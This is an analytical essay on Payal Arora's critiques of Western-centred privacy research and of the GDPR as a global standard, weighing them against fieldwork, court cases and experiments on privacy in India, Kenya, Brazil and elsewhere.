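# Payal Arora on Privacy, Surveillance and Data Protection in the Global South

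## Payal Arora's research and the debate it entered

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, studies how people use technology in daily life, especially poor people outside the West. She argues in two articles that scholars and lawmakers have treated the Western experience of privacy as universal. In "Decolonizing Privacy Studies" (2018; in print 2019), she criticizes how academics study privacy, and in "General Data Protection Regulation—A Global Standard?" (2019), she asks whether Europe's data law serves activists elsewhere.

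Arora earned her first degree in Bangalore, then studied in San Francisco and at Harvard, and finished a doctorate at Columbia University in 2009. That year she joined Erasmus University Rotterdam, where she became a full professor in 2019, according to her curriculum vitae (Arora, 2026). Both articles date from her time there. Since January 2024 she has held the chair in Inclusive AI Cultures at Utrecht. Google and Adobe have funded some of her recent research, but she reported no outside funding for the 2018 article or the earlier fieldwork paper.

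### Terms of the debate

Privacy and data protection overlap, but European lawyers increasingly treat them as separate rights. Privacy protects a person's home, family life and correspondence from intrusion. Data protection is a narrower set of rules on how organisations may collect, use and share information about people. The legal scholars Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, describe it as concerned with fair use and due process. A young woman whose brother reads her messages has lost some privacy, but data protection law will not help her. A bank that keeps a former customer's address for too long may break data protection law without anyone feeling exposed. Much of what Arora found in the field resembles the brother's intrusion, but the law she criticises mainly regulates organisations such as the bank.

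Datafication means turning people's identities and behaviour into data that someone can store, sort and analyse. For example, a company can record a friendship as a list of messages and the times they were sent, then use that list to sell advertising.

The Global South usually means the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, most of them former colonies. Arora mostly uses the term this way and warns that the region is "no monolithic entity", since its societies disagree about sexuality, policing and the rights of women, among other things. The media scholars Milan and Treré (2019), in *Big Data from the South(s)*, use the term more broadly. Their "Souths" include any place where people suffer discrimination or resist it, so an undocumented migrant in Europe belongs to one. They admit that this can make very different kinds of oppression look equivalent.

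Taking a decolonial approach means looking for colonial assumptions in present ideas and institutions and trying to replace them. In research, this includes asking whose experience is used to build theory and whose is used only for examples. Milan and Treré favour the approach because it starts from people at the margins, attends to material conditions as well as culture, and calls for past injustice to be repaired. But they do not want scholars to accept it uncritically, and they quote Kiran Asher's warning about "simple reversals" in which everything modern is bad and everything traditional is good.

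### How the GDPR works

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main data protection law and has applied since May 2018. Hoofnagle and colleagues trace many of its requirements to a 1995 directive, which few companies followed because the fines were low.

Under the GDPR, an organisation may use personal data only if it has one of six grounds, known as lawful bases. *Process personal data lawfully* lists them in a guide from the EDPB, the board on which Europe's national regulators sit. The person may have consented. The organisation may need the data to carry out a contract with that person, obey a law, protect someone's vital interests, or perform a task in the public interest. Or it may have a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh.

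Consent is one of six legal bases. An employer that reports salaries to the tax office does not ask its staff for permission, because the law requires the report. When an organisation does rely on consent, the standard is high. Hoofnagle and colleagues compare it to agreeing to medical treatment, and they think that in many settings no company could meet it. The rest of the law still applies after somebody consents, so the organisation must keep the data accurate and secure.

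In 2018 Arora objected that the GDPR's "emphasis on individual choice" assumes a high level of digital literacy. That is a fair description of the consent requests that flooded European screens that year, many of which Hoofnagle and colleagues suspect were themselves illegal, but it describes the law's text less well. Her objection is stronger when applied to the individual rights in the law. People can ask for a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, have mistakes corrected, object to some uses and, in certain cases, have the data deleted or moved to another provider. To use any of these rights, a person has to know who holds the data and write to them.

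Each member state has an independent regulator, which hears complaints, investigates and can order an organisation to stop what it is doing. For the most serious breaches it can impose a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In 2017, before the GDPR took effect, the French regulator fined Facebook 150,000 euros, the most it could then impose. Under the GDPR, the Irish regulator fined Meta's Irish company nearly 400 million euros over Facebook and Instagram. That case led Fazlioglu, in *Refresher*, to remind privacy professionals of the six bases.

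The GDPR binds a company with no office in Europe if the company offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. A company that must comply also has to impose limits, by contract, on the suppliers who handle its data. Hoofnagle and colleagues remark that these suppliers feel the pressure as coming from their business partners, not from any government. A software firm in Nairobi with one German client can end up following European law in this way.

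The European Commission can issue an adequacy decision, which declares that another country protects personal data about as well as the EU does and lets data flow there without extra safeguards. Kanstinger (2026) reports in *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* that Brazil and the EU adopted such decisions about each other in January 2026. There were 16 earlier decisions, according to Duball in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*, and the Commission will review Brazil's status every four years. The law firm Conesa Legal's list of approved jurisdictions includes Jersey, Guernsey and the Faroe Islands, but only Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay from what people usually call the Global South. It doesn't include India or any African country.

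### Big data and the poor

Before she wrote about the GDPR, Arora wrote about how big data affected poor people. *The Bottom of the Data Pyramid* (Arora, 2016) begins with a double standard, in which people are sceptical of big data in the West but praise the same techniques as tools of empowerment in the Global South. The title adapts a phrase from the business scholar C. K. Prahalad, who called the world's four billion or so poorest people the "bottom of the pyramid" and urged companies to see them as consumers instead of recipients of aid. Arora thinks this mixing of profit and good works protects data projects from criticism. She wrote that opposing Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, had become much the same as opposing the poor.

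One of her more modest cases is Ushahidi, a platform that turns messages from the public into maps for relief workers. It had a map of Haiti running four days after the 2010 earthquake, ahead of any other agency. An independent evaluation the next year found that relief organisations made little use of it. Many messages lacked detail, and volunteers sometimes deliberately filed general pleas for food or water under the wrong heading to get attention sooner. Another case is a program for diagnosing illness in Himalayan villages that had few doctors. When surveyors asked villagers about their health, most answers were recorded as "Other", because the villagers' troubles were hunger, long hours in the fields or child marriage, and the designers had provided only for the diseases of Western medicine.

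Arora also objects to the idea that poor people go online mainly to look for useful information. Development researchers like to describe farmers looking up crop prices, but the studies she cites describe young people flirting on their phones in Indian slums and others playing games in Brazilian internet cafés. If most people spend their time online this way, most of the data about them comes from these activities, and a privacy researcher who looks only at health and farming apps will miss that data.

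The paper is a critique based on other people's studies and a few of Arora's earlier ones, with no new fieldwork. Its cases show that admired projects can fail the people they were meant for. Arora also claims that opinion about such projects was "overwhelmingly positive", but she would have needed to sample the coverage to show this, and she offers only a handful of quotations from officials and journalists. The sceptical evaluation of Ushahidi was already five years old when she cited it.

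### Love and privacy on Facebook

Arora and Scheiber (2017) report the fieldwork in a different paper, *Slumdog romance*. They studied romance on Facebook to compare how young people in poor neighbourhoods of Brazil and India think about privacy. The project added Brazil to earlier work by Rangaswamy and Arora (2015), who had studied mobile Facebook in Indian slums and argued that romance and play deserved attention from development researchers.

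The study had 44 participants, aged 14 to 27. Half lived in Brazil (12 in Belo Horizonte and 10 in Rio de Janeiro) and half in India (12 in Isnapur, a small town near Hyderabad, and 10 in Ludhiana, in the north). The researchers interviewed them and then held focus groups, in which participants helped interpret the interview findings. The researchers also watched what participants did on Facebook and photographed their phones, which let them check the privacy settings and compare the apps on the screen with the ones participants said they used.

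Participants in both countries struggled to say what privacy was. Their languages had no obvious word for it, and the usual first answer was "no idea". But they still distinguished between messaging apps, which were for private matters, and Facebook, which was public.

Beyond that, the two groups differed. The Indians mostly gave true information about themselves online and readily accepted strangers as friends. About a quarter of their Facebook friends were people they had never met and did not expect to meet. Arora and Scheiber attribute this to the barriers between the sexes. Where families arrange marriages and a boy can hardly speak to a girl outside the family, Facebook may be his only chance to talk to one. The Brazilians rejected most strangers and disliked other people handling their phones, although many gave their passwords to a boyfriend or girlfriend.

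Openness exposed young men at the Indian research sites to swindlers, who set up fake profiles of girls, professed love and then asked for mobile phone credit. The young men learned to spot these profiles. One tested accounts by sending "how are you", because fake ones nearly always answered "hot". Indian girls were more cautious than boys. They restricted who could see their photographs, and some had abandoned accounts because strangers stalked them.

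The most surprising result concerns sexual images published without consent, usually by a former partner. The young Indian women sided with the women in the videos, while many of the Brazilian women at least partly blamed the victim for letting anyone film her. Arora and Scheiber describe India as the more patriarchal setting, so one might have expected harsher judgements there. They consider whether women share in patriarchy by shaming one another, but recognise that this would not explain the Indian responses. They suggest that tighter restrictions may breed solidarity, but leave the question open.

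They conclude from this that the Brazilians resembled young Americans more than they resembled the Indians, and that "North" and "South" are therefore poor categories for thinking about privacy. They propose to treat privacy as a literacy that people learn as they meet new risks, rather than as a culture's fixed value. In *Fifty Shades of Privacy*, a conference paper on the same 44 people, Arora (2016) more bluntly calls privacy "a universal human need" that takes different forms, and rejects the old division between a collectivist East and an individualist West. That division is an example of essentialism, which treats all members of a group as if they shared one nature. Arora's position is thus quite different from the claim that people in poor countries care less about privacy.

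A study of 44 people is enough to challenge the sweeping claim that poor young people in the Global South share one attitude to privacy, since these 44 did not. Work of this kind is also good at finding things that survey designers would not have thought to ask about, such as the test for fake girlfriends.

The study doesn't show how common any of this is in Brazil or India, and even the contrast between the two groups is shaky, because the researchers recruited them differently. In Belo Horizonte, all the participants came from one night school and were interviewed there. In Rio, the researchers found participants through community leaders, and in Isnapur they approached people in squares and playgrounds. Students who talk to a visitor at school may well sound more careful about the internet than teenagers in a park, whatever their nationality. The account of the method does not give the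 number of women in each group, so the finding about blame could rest on very few participants. The researchers interviewed no Americans, so that comparison relies on other people's published studies. Arora called the project exploratory and the group a "small cohort", which seems right.

### The special issue

*Decolonizing Privacy Studies* appeared in "Big Data from the South", a special issue of the journal *Television & New Media* that Milan and Treré introduced. They wanted scholars to stop assuming that datafication works everywhere as it does in Western democracies, an assumption they call data universalism. They also wanted researchers to study what people at the margins do with data, as well as what states and companies do to them, and to take seriously the alternatives these people imagine. In making the case for the project, they cite Arora when they say that debates on surveillance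 still start from Western concerns, and they borrow her phrase "bottom of the data pyramid".

Other contributors drew the comparison with colonialism more strongly than Arora did. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, for example, argued that companies now appropriate human life through data much as empires once appropriated land. In a closing commentary in the same issue, Segura and Waisbord cautioned against assuming that people in the South must relate to data differently from people in the North and, more generally, against treating "the South" as if it had a fixed character.

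Arora's fieldwork would have illustrated their point well, since the Brazilians she studied looked so much like Americans. Her article hardly uses it. She cites her study with Scheiber once, on how family honour makes women watchful online, and doesn't mention the contrast between Brazil and India.

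## Arora's case that privacy research generalises from the West

In "Decolonizing Privacy Studies", Arora argues that researchers have built their theories of privacy mostly on studies of white, middle-class people in Western countries. She offers illustrations but no new data, and her claim about who was studied rests on two earlier publications. She is probably right about the imbalance, but she doesn't show how large it is because she doesn't count how many privacy studies recruited people elsewhere.

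Arora also objects to attempts by economists and others to measure what privacy is "worth" to people, as if it were a currency to spend on discounts or convenience. She thinks this lets the market define privacy. Her other complaint is that development researchers study poor people mostly to learn how technology can raise their incomes or improve their health. She says this field works closely with governments, technology companies and international agencies, and often tests new surveillance technology on people with few rights, so she would not expect it to put privacy first.

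The Meeker report, a yearly review of internet trends, included a survey in which 60 percent of Saudis said they shared "everything" or "most things" online, compared with 15 percent of Americans and 10 percent of the French. A common interpretation was that Saudis care less about their privacy, which is the kind of conclusion Arora objects to.

Arora rejects that inference but hardly explains why it fails. One problem is that respondents may have counted only what they would consider putting online, so a woman who would never post a photograph of her face could sincerely say that she shares most things. The percentages, as Arora reports them, don't distinguish sharing with thirty cousins from sharing with the public. Restrictions at home can also make people more open online, as Arora and Scheiber found among young Indian men. Saudis may still care less about privacy, but this survey can't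 settle whether they do.

Arora also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that everyone wants the same privacy as Europeans. She hopes for what the psychologist Michelle Fine calls "provocative generalizability", which roughly means findings from one place that raise good questions about others. To produce such findings, she proposes that researchers use past abuse to predict harm, stop assuming that surveillance always runs from North to South, and study how people play online.

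### Predicting harm from past abuse

Samira, who lives in a slum in Gujarat, hesitates to declare that she is Muslim when she enrols in Aadhaar. Hindu extremists have used state databases to target Muslims before. Johan, from a township in Cape Town, is nervous about South Africa's new Smart ID, because the apartheid government used its population register to segregate people by race. Arora describes each in a sentence or two and doesn't say whether she interviewed them.

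She traces such systems to colonial rule. In the nineteenth century the British used fingerprints to police their colonies, and in India they tied privileges to caste and kept records of both. Indian land records today can include the owner's caste and religion along with the title. Arora accepts that recording these details may harm nobody, but says the violation comes when an official looks up a person's caste and refuses to serve them. Other scholars had worried about unforeseeable harms from new methods of analysing data. Arora replies that anyone who knows which groups suffered in the past can already guess which will suffer next.

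Aadhaar is a fair test of this, and Arora supplied much of the evidence herself a few months later in a working paper, *Benign dataveillance* (Arora, 2019). She first describes the system's benefits. In 2010, about 50 percent more households were drawing India's cooking fuel subsidy than the census suggested existed, because corrupt officials had invented some of them. Aadhaar helped the government remove these "ghosts". In Kerala, Aadhaar made it harder for shopkeepers to sell subsidised grain privately, although thieves still stole grain before it reached the shops.

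But the scanners often failed to read manual labourers' fingerprints, which their work had worn down, and cataracts interfered with the iris scans of millions more. Some people lost their food rations as a result. The economist Reetika Khera argued that part of what the government counted as savings was food and money withheld from people who were entitled to them. Arora describes an old woman in Jharkhand who starved after someone diverted her pension to another account. She notes that many victims of starvation were poor Muslims, members of remote tribes or Dalits, the caste once called "untouchable".

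Past exclusion therefore helped to predict who would suffer, but it was a poor guide to the kind of harm. Samira feared that the state would identify her, whereas many people lost rations because a machine could not identify them. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 bars officials from collecting religion or caste when they issue a number, though a person's name often reveals both. Someone who had planned only for persecution would have included that safeguard but overlooked the problem of worn fingerprints.

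A history of abuse can also make people want to be on a register. Rattan (2025), in *Problematizing Privacy and Surveillance from the Streets of Delhi*, describes several years of fieldwork among street vendors, most of whom were keen to enrol in Aadhaar. A Muslim tailor advised keeping every kind of identity card, since people without one "get discarded". He had once owned eight voter cards. After India passed a law in 2019 that eased citizenship for refugees of several religions but not for Muslims, Muslims hurried to get their papers in order. Samira's hesitation and the tailor's eagerness to hold cards could come from the same fear.

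The stakes have grown since Arora wrote. In *Datafication and the Erosion of Citizenship Rights*, Narayanan and Ramesh (2026) follow a child in rural India who gets an Aadhaar number soon after birth, then a student number and a health number. They argue that these systems hide errors and put administrative convenience ahead of citizens' rights.

### Surveillance by Southern states and companies

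Arora thinks the colonial comparison is complicated because Western companies are not the only ones conducting surveillance. Chinese firms such as Alibaba and Tencent now compete with Western ones in Africa, and after independence some African elites brought back the racial hierarchies they had fought. She wants scholars to look for similarities between empires, whether the rulers are foreign or local.

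In *Benign dataveillance*, Arora asks whether the Indian and Chinese governments' data systems might amount to a new kind of democracy. She discusses China's plan for a "social credit" system to rate every citizen's trustworthiness, and a commercial forerunner, Sesame Credit, which scored shoppers from 350 to 950 and let high scorers rent a car without a deposit. Arora lists advantages that Western critics tended to ignore. Scores can help people with no credit history to borrow, and a court blacklist had put pressure on people who refused to pay their fines. In one poll, more than 70 percent of respondents approved of social credit.

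She also describes Xinjiang, where police made Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people, unlock their phones for inspection and install spyware, and sent them to "re-education" camps if they refused. She says she does not excuse censorship or oppression, but she concludes that scholars should leave the "moral high ground where rights become absolutes" and give more credit to efficient government.

This is the weakest of her arguments. A poll about a government programme is hard to interpret in a country where criticising the government is risky, and a national average cannot be used to tell how the minority whom the programme harms see it. Her own advice was to begin with the groups that a state has mistreated before, but here she begins with the state's legitimacy and reaches the Uighurs near the end. She was also judging a system that did not yet exist. China had no single score for every citizen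 by 2020, and Schroeder (2022), in *Aadhaar and the Social Credit System*, still found little research on how either country's system worked in practice.

The narrower claim, that Southern governments and companies can themselves violate privacy, holds up well. The vendors in Rattan's study would find it obvious. Municipal officers inspected their market three or four times a day, and vendors without permanent papers packed up their goods and ran. When the police arrested one vendor's son after a fight, they kept his phone and asked for his Aadhaar details before they would return it. He refused because he thought they might use the details to tie him to another crime, and the family eventually bribed the police.

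### What people hide when they play

Arora's third proposal is to look for privacy in "ludic", or playful, uses of technology, such as flirting, gaming and watching videos. She takes the idea from the game designer Eric Zimmerman, who declared in 2013 that play would define the century. But she objects that he assumed people were free to choose their games, when most play by rules that someone more powerful has set. When poor people find clever ways to hide, she says, others tend to call it deviance instead of play.

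Arora recommends paying attention to selective visibility, which means choosing to be seen by some people and hidden from others. For example, someone might post a picture for friends and block an uncle. Surveys that rank people from private to public do not capture this behaviour well.

The best evidence for this comes from women who share their phones. *Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women* (Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues, 2018) drew on interviews and focus groups with 199 participants in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Relatives regularly borrowed the women's phones or looked through them. About half of the women thought such checks acceptable, and the rest felt coerced. Sixty-four percent deleted particular messages, photographs or searches before anyone else could find them. Fewer, 29 percent, locked individual apps, since a visible lock could lead others to ask what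 they were hiding. After watching a slightly improper video, one woman searched for five or six on other subjects so that the app would stop recommending videos like the first.

The study also supports Arora's doubts about choice, because these women could not simply decline to share. But "play" is too cheerful a word for some of their experience online, since most of them had suffered abuse there. A stranger told one woman to talk to him every day or he would tell her family that they had been chatting. The threat worked because an ordinary conversation could ruin her reputation. The women were not a random sample, so the percentages describe only them.

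### Languages without a word for privacy

Arora writes that "privacy" has no direct translation in most of the world's languages. She doesn't examine the languages individually, and Hindi does have a word for it, *nijta*. In *Benign dataveillance* she mentions the argument that people seldom use this word in conversation, so privacy may be relative to culture.

The example of the women in South Asia is a good reason to resist that argument. Some described privacy as a Western import, like jeans and dating, and others said it was for rich women, but all of them used some way to keep things from the people around them. A researcher who considered only what they said about privacy would have concluded that they had no interest in it.

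People may also have other words for the same concerns. In the Delhi markets, Rattan often heard about *nazar*, the harm an envious look can do. One vendor chased away a neighbour because he would notice how many water bottles she sold. *Purdah*, literally "veil", refers to the customs that keep women out of sight. Both terms concern who may look at whom, though neither means privacy. Purdah can also confine a woman as well as protect her.

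Arora points out in her survey of theories that English speakers also disagree about what "privacy" means. So the missing translation is a good reason to distrust a questionnaire that puts one word into ten languages and compares the answers, but it is weak evidence about whether people have the concept. Readers could easily take Arora's remark to mean that people lack it, though she never says so and elsewhere calls privacy a universal need.

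### Whether poor people care about privacy

At the end of *Benign dataveillance*, Arora writes that "privacy has long been a luxury". She means that poor people have lived for generations with surveys, officials and crowded homes, and she adds that privacy is still about dignity. The sentence describes who has had privacy, but someone could quote it as a claim about who wants it.

The Indian government had recently made that claim in court. In 2012 K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged Aadhaar as a violation of privacy, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether Indians had a constitutional right to privacy. Two old judgments suggested that they did not. As Rattan recounts, the attorney general argued that an "elite few" could not invoke their bodily integrity to block a scheme that served millions of poor households. In 2017 nine judges ruled unanimously against the government.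 They held that privacy is part of the right to life and personal liberty, and refused to trade civil rights for welfare, because citizens need the freedom to examine welfare programmes and say whether they work. A year later the court upheld the Aadhaar law itself, but stopped private companies from demanding an Aadhaar number as a condition of service.

The judgment complicates the view that the West imposes individual privacy rights on India, since Indians brought the case and Indian judges decided it. "Decolonizing Privacy Studies" appeared a year later and doesn't mention the judgment. But the judges reasoned in just the way Arora criticises. They cited Locke and Kant, relied heavily on courts in Britain, the United States, Canada and South Africa, and declared the values they found there universal. A ruling by nine judges also doesn't show what a labourer in Bihar would give up for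 privacy.

CGAP, a group based at the World Bank that works on financial services for the poor, tested this with real loans. *Study Shows Kenyan Borrowers Value Data Privacy, Even During Pandemic* describes how callers offered people in Kibera, a Nairobi slum, a choice between two one-week loans of 500 shillings, about five dollars. One cost 20 shillings and let the lender keep the borrower's data and pass it on. The other cost 30 and required the lender to anonymise the data and either delete it after use or ask again. Of the 171 people who heard the whole offer, 100 borrowed, and 52 of them chose the more expensive loan. In an earlier version with imaginary loans, 64 percent chose it.

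The fact that 52 of the 100 borrowers chose the private loan is weak evidence that they valued privacy, because random choice would produce a similar split and the loan cost only ten shillings more. The 71 people who turned down both loans provide stronger evidence, since half of them refused because they did not want to show the lender their recent mobile payments. Altogether, about 87 of the 171 people either paid for privacy or went without a loan to protect it, at a time when the pandemic had left many of them short of money. Some others took the cheaper loan because they wrongly thought that the private one would rule them out of future loans.

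The Indian experiment reversed the offer. Customers sending money home could get 20 rupees off a fee of typically 30 to 80 rupees if they let the company use their phone number and location for marketing, according to CGAP's *Data Privacy Concerns Influence Financial Behaviors in India, Kenya*. The researchers collected 210 responses before India's lockdown and 632 during it, and most customers refused in both periods. Those sending the smallest sums were the least likely to accept, although the discount was worth most to them. Many were afraid of fraud, and one said, "Something or the other happens with poor people". This fear is partly about losing money, and a secure bank account might relieve it without any change in privacy.

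*When Privacy Protects but Excludes* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study of a much larger group, applicants to a big Indian online lender. Until 2019 the lender could see borrowers' call records and ring their friends and colleagues if they fell behind. Google then barred Android apps from collecting these records. The study compared Android users with iPhone users, whom the change did not affect. It covered more than 200,000 applications from 2017 to 2022, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Privacy Comes at a Cost for Fintech Borrowers*. Applications from Android users rose by about 26 percent, even though the lender became stricter and its approval rate for them fell by 16 to 18 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that borrowers valued keeping their call records private at 14.3 percent of a month's income. Another version of the study put the figure between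 20.8 and 36.3 percent, so the number depends heavily on the model.

Some of the new applicants may have expected to miss payments and been glad that nobody could shame them for it. The applicants' incomes and credit scores did not change, which is partial evidence against this. The experience of a vendor in Rattan's market shows why honest borrowers might also have stayed away. After he missed a couple of payments, a loan company went through his phone directory and rang relatives in his village to abuse them.

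Alongside this benefit, loan approvals fell, most sharply for people who were young, had low incomes, belonged to disadvantaged castes or had never borrowed before. Agarwal and colleagues found that getting one of these loans raised a person's chance of borrowing from any formal lender over the next four years by 13.7 percentage points. They still calculate a small overall gain for consumers, of 0.53 percent. But they assume that every potential borrower benefits equally from privacy, and an average gain does little for people who no longer get a loan.

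All three experiments put a price on privacy, a method Arora distrusts, but they are the strongest evidence for her view that poor people want privacy. Tang, in *The Value of Privacy*, used the same method with online borrowers in China and estimated that they valued their social network identity and their employer's contact details at 230 yuan. People other than Western economists also see sharing data as a trade-off. In surveys from 2025, summarised in Cenfri's *A fair exchange*, Kenyans with high and low incomes alike regarded their data as an asset and weighed what they might gain by sharing it against the risks.

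Arora's objection to pricing is still sound where people have no real chance to refuse. Nobody offers a young woman in Lahore a discount for letting her brother read her messages. An experimenter could invent such an offer, but her answer would help little in understanding her situation.

### Whether "Global South" repeats the mistake

Arora wants to dismantle essentialism, yet she writes about "users in the Global South" and "the everyday Western user" as if each were a type. In her defence, she warns that the South is not a single bloc and says her approach would suit marginalised people anywhere. She also cites work on how American agencies monitor welfare recipients, who are Western and have little privacy.

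The term "Global South" is useful for describing whom researchers have left out, but much less useful for explaining how people behave, because the differences within it are so large. Borrowers in Kibera paid extra for privacy. In the Center for Financial Inclusion's *Privacy Perceptions, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, Indonesian focus group participants valued privacy but would not pay more for it. The methods differed, so this may not reflect a difference between Kenyans and Indonesians. Either way, nobody could have predicted either result just from knowing that the country was in the Global South.

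Other scholars who take up Arora's programme can slip into essentialism too. Rattan quotes her call to question Western ideas of selfhood, then argues that personhood in India is not that of an autonomous individual. Rattan's evidence is that vendors share phones, bank accounts and payment codes with relatives and neighbours. One vegetable seller took payments through the account of a friend who had moved to Saudi Arabia. This observation is useful, because a lender who studies the seller's payment record may be studying someone else's. But sharing an account does not show that people lack a sense of what is theirs. A woman who sold jewellery in another Delhi market had her payment app removed because her sons kept withdrawing her earnings without asking.

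## Whether the GDPR can serve as a global standard

Data protection law gives rights to individuals, so people who share phones and accounts may struggle to use those rights. In *General data protection regulation—a global standard?*, Arora (2019) asks more broadly whether laws meant to curb digital surveillance help activists in the Global South who want to change their societies. She starts from the premise that laws serve political interests, "often rooted in neocolonial ideologies", and that states do not necessarily write or enforce them to protect everyone. She argues that many people in the West treat the law as almost sacred, but that marginalised people elsewhere may see it differently.

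Arora asks her readers to recognise that activists have long distrusted the law, to put more energy into local governance and less into national and transnational regulation, and to shift from individual rights to collective ones. She also asks them to consider why people may want publicity more than privacy, and to look for activism in "everyday creative insurgencies" instead of grand movements.

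Her objections in 2018 were more practical. In "Decolonizing Privacy Studies", Arora argued that exporting the GDPR left countries in the Global South little room to build their own privacy norms into technology. She said the new laws assumed digital literacy and would burden young technology industries, and that governments had few means of enforcing them. She accepted that the GDPR was well intended, but warned that it could hinder people's participation online and become a "neocolonial entity".

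### The spread of European rules

The International Association of Privacy Professionals counted 144 countries with comprehensive data privacy laws by January 2025, covering about four-fifths of the world's population. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which cites the count, describes the GDPR as the template for the laws of Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya. It attributes this to the "Brussels effect", the tendency of other countries to adopt EU rules because the European market is large. This account is too simple for South Africa, whose parliament passed its law in 2013, three years before the EU adopted the GDPR.

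Elizabeth Denham, who became Britain's information commissioner in 2016, thinks countries adapt the GDPR to their own legal systems. She told Canadian legislators, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that many African and South American countries "are not copying and pasting the GDPR" but take inspiration from it and share its principles. Denham sat on the EU board that oversaw the GDPR's introduction, so she is hardly neutral about it. She also chaired the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of regulators, for three years, and would have known many of the officials involved.

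Her account is a better answer to the charge that countries copy the GDPR than to the charge that they are pressured into following it. The legal scholar Vatanparast (2020) points out in *Designed to Serve Mankind?* that India sells software and data services to Europe, so it has a commercial reason to satisfy European regulators. The same rules might hold back other parts of its economy. This pressure is much weaker than colonial rule, but India's government is not entirely free to choose its rules if it risks losing exports.

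Arora also objected that "privacy" has no direct translation in most languages. Yang and Yan (2026), in *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation*, offer a way around this problem, which is to stop justifying data protection as privacy. A villager can want the ration office to correct her record even if her language has no word for privacy. The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970, when European governments were planning computerised population registers. Such laws set conditions for using records, whether or not the records contained anything private. Yang and Yan report that Chinese courts have dismissed many data protection claims because the information was not private, which illustrates the harm that confusing data protection with privacy can do.

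### Critics who want opposite things

Vatanparast reached conclusions similar to Arora's at about the same time. The first version of her critique, *Designed to serve mankind?*, appeared on Völkerrechtsblog in May 2019, seven months before Arora's article. She argues that the GDPR turns citizens, who could debate who should collect data and who should share in the profits, into "data subjects", who get individual rights and companies that have completed their compliance checks. Data collection continues much as before. She also points out that companies often profit from patterns across large groups, so one person's data can reveal something about people who never consented.

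In *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, calls the spread of European rules "regulatory imperialism" and argues that GDPR-like laws have seriously hindered innovation. Vatanparast and ITIF both use the language of empire, but Vatanparast thinks the GDPR is too lenient on technology companies, whereas ITIF thinks it is too strict. Accepting that the GDPR is neocolonial therefore doesn't settle whether lawmakers should make it stricter or looser. Arora's worry about young technology industries is closer to ITIF's position, but her call for collective rights is closer to Vatanparast's.

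The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that differences between developing countries' data laws also raise costs for businesses and may discourage them from expanding into those markets. It suggests that countries in the Global South harmonise their rules, but expects them to have trouble agreeing on basic definitions. Arora was concerned in 2018 about the burden on small technology firms, and her preference for local governance could increase it. For example, a start-up in Nairobi that wants customers in Lagos might well prefer following one foreign standard to following both Kenyan and Nigerian rules.

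Activists also have to comply with the GDPR. Franz, Hayes and Hannah, in *Civil Society Organizations and General Data Protection Regulation Compliance*, surveyed non-profit groups for the Open Society Foundations and found that three-quarters had paid lawyers or consultants for advice. Half said the cost of compliance was negligible, but almost a third had spent up to 10,000 euros. One very small group spent 40,000 euros, a third of its annual budget, after a data breach and an investigation. Many groups needlessly asked everyone on their mailing lists to consent again, and some lost a large share of their subscribers. Franz and colleagues strongly support the GDPR and blame much of these problems on bad advice. They also wanted to know whether powerful opponents could use the law to harass activists.

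### Distrust of the law

Indian activists have good reasons to distrust the law. Citing Arora, Vatanparast names Aadhaar, colonialism and the sedition law of 1870 as reasons Indian concerns differ from those behind the GDPR. The British jailed Gandhi under this law, and independent India kept it until 2024, when a similar offence replaced it. People who have seen the state prosecute its critics may not expect it to protect their data.

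Bangladesh's new laws give Arora further reason to doubt that the GDPR can serve as a global standard. In 2023 a flaw in the government's birth and death registration system exposed the personal information of more than 50 million people. Two years later the government issued three ordinances, on personal data, cyber security and data governance, which Saha, Chan and Sultana analyse in *When Data Protection Fails to Protect* (2026). The authority meant to enforce the rules is attached to the prime minister's office, and the prime minister also chairs the board that sets policy. The government chooses the board's only civil society member and can remove that person early. The personal data ordinance exempts national security, policing and taxation from its main rules on consent and lawful use.

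The ordinance also requires technology that the state may not have. When an organisation corrects someone's data, it must also correct the backups and record the change in a blockchain or something equivalent. Many courtrooms in Bangladesh have no equipment to play a video. Saha and colleagues studied the text of laws that were only months old, so they can show why enforcement is likely to fail but not that it has.

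Their findings support Arora's forecast of weak enforcement, but they are poor evidence against the GDPR itself, because it requires an independent regulator and Bangladesh left that out. Yang and Yan cite studies that found the same weakness across much of Asia, where countries have adopted laws inspired by Europe but do little to enforce them. They partly attribute this to collectivist cultures that care less about individual privacy, the kind of division between East and West that Arora rejects. Bangladesh suggests a simpler explanation, that governments do not like to be regulated. European regulators are not always strong either, and Yang and Yan concede that some are overloaded and short of money.

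Kenya is the best counterexample to Arora's pessimism. The Engine Room's *Using the GDPR in civil society, data rights and social justice work* describes how Kenya passed a data protection law in November 2019, soon after many Kenyans objected to a new national identity system called Huduma Namba. Critics were suspicious of the timing. But in 2021 the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, used the law to challenge the system, and the High Court blocked the rollout of the identity cards because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data. The victory was limited, since a later government launched another digital identity scheme. Still, activists in the Global South used a European-style rule to stop their own state, which they could hardly have done without a national law.

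### Local control and India's law

The Centre for Internet and Society's *Reconfiguring Data Governance* proposes one form of local governance for India, in which enforcement bodies would work with affected communities to identify harms and design remedies. This fits Arora's recommendation well, but those bodies would have no power over a large company without national legislation.

Vatanparast hoped that local debate would correct the GDPR's faults, and she used India as her example. A government committee published a white paper in 2017, invited comments and held meetings in four cities. The SaveOurPrivacy campaign drafted its own model law, the Indian Privacy Code. The Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi complained that the official draft put the digital economy ahead of individual rights. These groups took local conditions seriously, but they wanted stronger privacy rights against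 the state and companies. On this evidence, the individualism of data protection law troubled Indian activists less than it troubles the scholars who criticise it on their behalf.

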